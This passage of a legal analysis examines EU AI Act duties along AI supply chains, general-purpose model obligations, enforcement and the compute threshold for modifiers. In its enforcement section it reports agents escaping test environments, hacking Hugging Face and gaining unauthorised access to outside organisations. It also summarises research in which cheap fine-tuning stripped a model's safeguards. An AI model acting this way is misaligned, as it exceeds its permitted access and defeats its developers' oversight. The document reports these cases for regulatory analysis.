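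Schnurr proposes choosing the channel according to how sensitive the information is. A supplier could publish an input's purpose and main functions, and share test results with the provider under a non-disclosure agreement. It could send the most sensitive material, such as details of security vulnerabilities, to an authority or a trusted private body that would check it on the provider's behalf. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for these last two channels. The parties could appoint a private checker by contract, but sending information to an authority instead of the provider changes who is owed the duty, and he thinks that would require official guidance.

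### Fines

Until July 2026, the Act's list of fines in Article 99(4) omitted Article 25. Member states could still punish a breach under their general power to set penalties, but EU law fixed no amount. A supplier that ignored a provider's questions might have faced a serious fine in one country and a warning in another.

The European Union closed this gap by adding the "obligations of providers and operators" under Article 25(2) and (4). Fines for breaching them can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the penalty rules reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and mid-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

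The new entry may not cover every supplier. The Act defines an "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The maker of a general-purpose model is a provider under the Act, but a company that only sells training data or a software tool may be none of these. The European Parliament's committees had proposed fines that explicitly named "third parties", but the final text does not use those words. If a data seller refuses to sign an agreement, an authority might therefore be able to fine only the company that asked for one.

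The AI Office has wider powers over the systems it supervises itself, which include most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can fine their providers for breaching any applicable provision, even one that Article 99(4) does not list. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply with a decision. These powers do not guarantee that the retailer will receive the documents it needs in time for its conformity assessment.

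### Tracing the chatbot back

The supply chain for the retailer's chatbot consists of a model maker, a chatbot maker and the retailer. Sometimes one company makes both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and ChatGPT. But Microsoft has built its Copilot system on OpenAI's models, and a system maker that uses another company's model may not have full information about it.

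The retailer needs information from both suppliers. To manage risks, it needs to know which ones they found, what they did about them and how widely they tested. To look for bias, it needs a description of the training data and the results of any bias tests. It also needs to know when the chatbot is likely to perform worse. After release, it needs prompt notice of updates and of incidents at other customers using the same model. Schnurr points out that Article 73 requires the provider to investigate serious incidents but does not oblige suppliers to assist, so the retailer would have to rely on its Article 25(4) agreement. It would also have to rely on that agreement for logs of what the chatbot did, since many of them may be stored on the suppliers' servers.

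The retailer could make a direct agreement with each supplier. The wording of Article 25(4) favours this, because it mentions only agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and third parties. Direct contact also prevents the chatbot maker from omitting or distorting what the model maker has to report. But the retailer may have no dealings with the model maker, and in a longer chain it may not know who all the suppliers are.

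The alternative is to pass information link by link. The retailer contracts with the chatbot maker, which collects what it needs from the model maker. Schnurr prefers this approach because it requires far fewer agreements and follows contracts that already exist. If 1,000 employers use a chatbot that depends on five upstream suppliers, direct contracting would require 6,000 agreements, while the link-by-link approach would require 1,005. He finds some support for it in Recital 88, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", because the retailer incorporated the chatbot rather than the model.

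Article 25(4) creates no duty between the model maker and the chatbot maker, because the chatbot maker is not the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot maker must instead rely on its contract with the model maker, and on the separate documentation that makers of general-purpose models owe to companies that build on them. If the contract doesn't cover bias tests, the chatbot maker may have nothing to pass on. For a link-by-link system to work, each company must therefore repeat the terms in its contract with the next supplier up. Schnurr asks for official guidance on how far Article 25(4) requires this.

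Cloud services lengthen the chain. An employer may rent a model through a platform such as Amazon Bedrock, adapt it with data from a specialist supplier, and connect it to a database that changes every day. Its contract for the model is with the platform, which may know little about how the model was trained. A description of the adaptation data may stay accurate for years, but one of the database could be out of date within a week. Schnurr therefore suggests agreements under which suppliers report changes without being asked and providers can ask specific questions when they find a problem.

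### Agents that call outside services

An AI agent can add suppliers while it is running. Suppose the retailer's agent ranks job applicants and checks their CVs by querying a search engine and a website that lists professional qualifications. The results may affect who gets an interview. Read literally, Article 25(4) could require a written agreement with each service, because the hiring system "uses" them. But the retailer may not know in advance which services the agent will choose, and the website's owner may never learn that its pages were used in a hiring decision. The open-source exception rarely helps, because a service that is free to use is not usually under an open-source licence.

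A system may also combine several agents, each with its own model. Schnurr describes a financial adviser made up of agents that analyse data, plan trades, execute them and evaluate risk. Their interaction can produce behaviour that none of the models shows alone, so even complete documentation from every model maker would not describe the combined system. Someone has to test it, most obviously the provider.

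Schnurr would deal with outside services by limiting Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. The search engine would then owe nothing. This is sensible for a service that cannot know how a stranger's software will use it, but it leaves the risk with the retailer, which would have to restrict the agent to services it has checked or show through testing that bad search results do not distort the rankings.

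### Should suppliers be able to opt out?

Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses under Article 25(4), for example in their terms of service. This declaration would not protect a supplier with a contract for the high-risk system if its marketing or other circumstances showed that it knew of the use and accepted it. He worries that rules written for high-risk AI will otherwise spread to ordinary digital services. Suppliers who face vague or excessive duties might refuse to serve high-risk customers, which would be a particular loss in fields such as medicine. Microsoft is one of the CERRE members that gave the series support or input. It sells both hosted models and finished AI systems, so it has a clear interest in how far suppliers' duties extend, though CERRE states that these members are not responsible for the content.

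The opposing argument, which appeals to companies that build on other firms' models and to civil-society groups, is that suppliers should have duties they cannot disclaim. A large supplier can easily add a disclaimer to its terms of service, and a small customer has little hope of negotiating it away. The model maker can document its training and tests once for thousands of customers, none of whom could reconstruct that information. Rejected applicants have no say in these contracts, although the Act's requirements exist partly to protect them. Schnurr concedes that unequal power and information can prevent the parties from reaching adequate terms, and that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when the provider needs it most.

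The European Parliament's committees proposed an amendment that would have bound model makers directly but kept the disclaimer, so the duty would still have been conditional. Because the exception covered the whole paragraph, a chatbot maker's disclaimer could have freed the model maker from the duty as well.

The fear that suppliers will withdraw is a weaker argument for disclaimers than it seems, because a supplier that disclaims high-risk uses has already refused on paper to serve those customers, though it may still collect their fees. Schnurr's exception for uses that the supplier knew of and accepted would cover the most obvious cases, but it would also give suppliers a reason not to ask what their customers do. A test of what the supplier could reasonably have foreseen would remove that incentive. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, foreseeable uses already help determine whether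 a general-purpose system is high-risk.

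## What do makers of general-purpose models owe, and when does someone who modifies a model take on their duties?

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system is for, much as a kettle maker's tests depend on knowing that customers will boil water. A company that trains a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of what its customers will build, which might include a hiring tool, a game and a tutoring service. If the company's duties depended only on intended purpose, it would either have none, because the model has no high-risk purpose, or have to assess every possible high-risk use. EU legislators argued over these outcomes from 2021 to 2023 before giving model makers duties of their own.

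### The dispute of 2021 to 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Its main duties fell on providers of systems with a high-risk purpose, and a company that gave a system such a purpose became the provider. In a recital, the Commission asked suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate". A software firm that built a hiring tool on a licensed model would have been responsible for the whole tool.

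The Council's position of December 2022, adopted days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, went much further. It would have applied the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them, to any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose. A maker could have avoided this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, but only if it did so in good faith. It would also have had to act against any misuse it discovered.

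Parliament's position of June 2023 placed duties on the makers of what it called "foundation models", regardless of how customers used the models. Makers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources, run a quality management system and register each model in an EU database. Parliament also wanted to make unfair contract terms non-binding when a supplier imposed them on a small company, but the final Act contains no such rule.

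In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against this approach. They wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology. Model makers would publish "model cards" describing their models and follow mandatory codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers.

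In December 2023 the negotiators reached a compromise that became Chapter V of the Act. All makers of general-purpose models must provide documentation and take copyright measures, with an exemption for some open-source models. Only makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks. The compromise kept codes of practice as a way to demonstrate compliance, but backed them with legal duties and fines.

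The best argument for placing duties on the model maker is that only the maker can correct certain faults at their source. If a language model scores applicants with foreign names lower, every hiring tool that uses the model may do the same. Each tool's provider can test for the fault and try to compensate, but none can change how the model was trained. Parliament and many civil-society groups took this view, which also suited companies that build on other firms' models.

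The opposing argument is that risk depends on use. A model maker cannot check whether a retailer's recruiters have the time and training to question a ranking, and strict duties on the model would also raise costs for harmless products. Large developers stood to benefit from this argument. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents *TIME* published the following year.

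Alex Engler and Andrea Renda, in a 2022 paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, favoured dividing duties according to what each company can do. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, develops a similar idea and lists four grounds for assigning a duty: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The model maker controls the training data and can foresee that a language model might help someone write malware, while the deployer controls who uses the system and whether a person checks its output.

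These grounds can conflict when a company publishes its model for anyone to download, because it can foresee misuse but has little power to stop it. Teichmann attributes the Act's lighter rules for open-source models to this loss of control, but that explanation is incomplete because the lighter rules don't apply to the most capable models, where a loss of control matters most. The Commission instead cites open models' contribution to research and the transparency that publication already provides.

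### What every model maker owes

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models Chapter V covers. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only an indication, and a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the category even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

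Under Article 53, the maker must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. It must also give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their systems, without waiting for a request. This duty applies whether or not the use is high-risk, whereas Article 25(4) requires supply agreements only for high-risk systems.

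Annex XII lists what these documents must contain. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and size, the inputs and outputs it handles, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type, origin and curation of its data. The list does not expressly include the results of bias tests, which the provider of a hiring tool would want. The maker must describe the model's limitations, but a general warning about bias would not show how the model treats job applicants. A retailer that only puts a finished chatbot to a new use does not integrate the model, so it may have to get even this limited information from the chatbot maker.

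Makers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documents if they publish the model's weights (the numerical values set in training), its architecture and information on its use. They still owe the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models whose licence forbids commercial use or requires payment above a certain number of users.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus left Articles 53 and 55 unchanged.

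### Added duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that can spread through the many systems that use it. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Developers plan their computing needs in advance, so this may happen before training starts. The maker can argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from the amount of computation used to train it. But it cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

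Article 55 requires the maker to evaluate the model, including through tests designed to provoke harmful behaviour, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The maker must also protect the model against theft and other attacks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties continue after release. They are the nearest equivalent in Chapter V to a manufacturer's responsibility for safety, although they cover only systemic risks, which would rarely include a biased ranking in one retailer's hiring tool.

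Makers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign it must explain its own methods and may receive more requests for information.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the duties in Chapter V. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order a maker to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a maker up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office if the maker breaks the rules, for example by withholding the Annex XII documentation.

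The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Makers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency. Most of the requests went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

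Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about two incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. In one incident, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model maker or ordered a recall.

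*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. According to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), the difficulty lies with models that escape while still in testing. Most product-law duties begin when a product reaches the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A developer could therefore argue that Article 55 duties do not apply to an unreleased model.

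If the developer later releases the model, the Commission's guidelines also cover the period before release. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, later versions by the same developer count as the same model, and risk assessment must cover the whole lifecycle. The guidelines also treat cyberattacks related to the model, and a model copying itself out of the developer's control, as serious incidents. This reading suits the risk, since a model can do damage before anyone sells it, but it is harder to apply to a model that never reaches the market.

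### Who supervises systems built on the models

If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office generally has sole authority to supervise both. The Omnibus extended this authority to models and systems made by different companies in the same "undertaking", such as two subsidiaries of one group. According to the recitals, national authorities still supervise some systems, particularly where a specialised regulator already exists.

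The AI Office also supervises deployers within the same undertaking, but national authorities supervise other deployers. If a retailer uses a hiring tool whose vendor also trained the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the vendor and a national authority supervises the retailer. If the vendor licensed the model from an unrelated company, the national authority normally supervises the vendor too, and the AI Office supervises only the model maker. An investigation into a biased ranking of applicants might then involve two authorities, each with access to different documents.

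A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system under the Office's exclusive supervision. The Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it will not.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that changes someone else's model can become the provider of the modified model. The Act does not specify how large the change must be. The guidelines require a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

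A language model's training compute is commonly estimated as six times its number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold at which someone who modifies that model takes on its maker's duties is a third of that, about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

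If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it must instead use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. The 70-billion-parameter model is below the systemic-risk line, so the fixed threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Modification of the 70-billion-parameter model | Compute used | Share of original | Provider if the original figure is known? | Provider under the fallback? |
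|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of CVs | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0007% | No | No |
| Further training on 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 0.7% | No | Yes |
| Further training on 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes | Yes |

The fine-tuning on CVs is 50,000 times too small to reach the normal threshold. The middle row shows a weakness in the fallback, which can make a company with a large project a provider just because the original maker kept its figures secret.

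The company in the last row needs technical documentation only for its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The original maker remains responsible for the original model, so the modification adds a provider, whereas rebranding under the 2008 product template replaces one.

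The limit is much stricter for systemic-risk models. A company that exceeds it when modifying one must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55 for the resulting model. A modifier can also turn a smaller model into a systemic-risk model. The guidelines count the compute used to train the original weights, so training the 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the systemic-risk threshold.

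Who counts as the modifier is sometimes unclear. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without releasing the weights. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor, so the original developer might count as the modifier.

A company can become a model's provider without modifying it. This can happen when a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model on the EU market, but a customer outside the EU builds the model into a product sold in the EU. The Commission then treats the customer as the model's provider, with all the documentation duties, even though the customer may know little about how the model was trained.

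The guidelines do not appear to have changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives them two 2026 dates, but it describes the original 10²³ threshold, and the European Commission's own page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025.

### Is computing power the right test?

A small modification can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which the model followed almost any harmful instruction. A modification that takes relatively little computing can also improve a model's capabilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek turned its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1-Zero with less than 5% of the computing time that V3 had taken,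 and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. If another company had made this modification, the computing used would probably have been far below the one-third threshold.

The relative threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original model. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, another company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. That is ten times the amount at which a newly trained model is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

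The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy. It chose compute because companies can estimate it before they start, without running a disputed set of tests. A spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether the rules cover them. The Commission also wanted to spare the many small firms that adapt models. It made the threshold relative to treat small and large models alike, because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same amount of data.

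A firm that fine-tunes a model on CVs benefits from certainty. The fine-tuning may still affect job applicants, but the high-risk rules can deal with that, because a company that turns the model into a hiring tool becomes the provider of the *system* regardless of how much compute it used. Those rules may not cover a model that someone has altered to assist with cyberattacks, because it may have no listed high-risk use.

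For such changes, the guidelines implicitly rely on the original maker. They justify the threshold for systemic-risk models partly on the ground that the maker cannot reasonably foresee the effects of a very large modification, which implies that it should consider smaller, foreseeable ones in its own risk assessment. This is realistic if the maker hosts the model, since it can screen customers' training data and test the results. If it plans to publish the weights, it can test beforehand how easily others could remove the safeguards, but it cannot stop them from doing so after release.

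*The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, 2025) proposes combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risks. Teichmann suggests asking how far the model's behaviour has changed or whether the modifier has given it a high-risk use. The second criterion would duplicate the rules on high-risk systems. He calls the need for guidance urgent but doesn't discuss the one-third test, which the Commission had published almost a year earlier.

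A behavioural test would catch the ten-example attack, but the modifier would have to test the model before knowing whether the duties applied, and the answer would depend on which tests it ran. Hacker and Holweg's combination is more promising if the risk assessment is confined to a few serious changes, such as removing safeguards from a systemic-risk model. The present guidelines leave some room for this, since the one-third threshold is only an "indicative" criterion for a significant change. But the European Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers "specifically" when they exceed one third. A firm that relied on that statement would have good reason to object if the AI Office applied a stricter test without warning.
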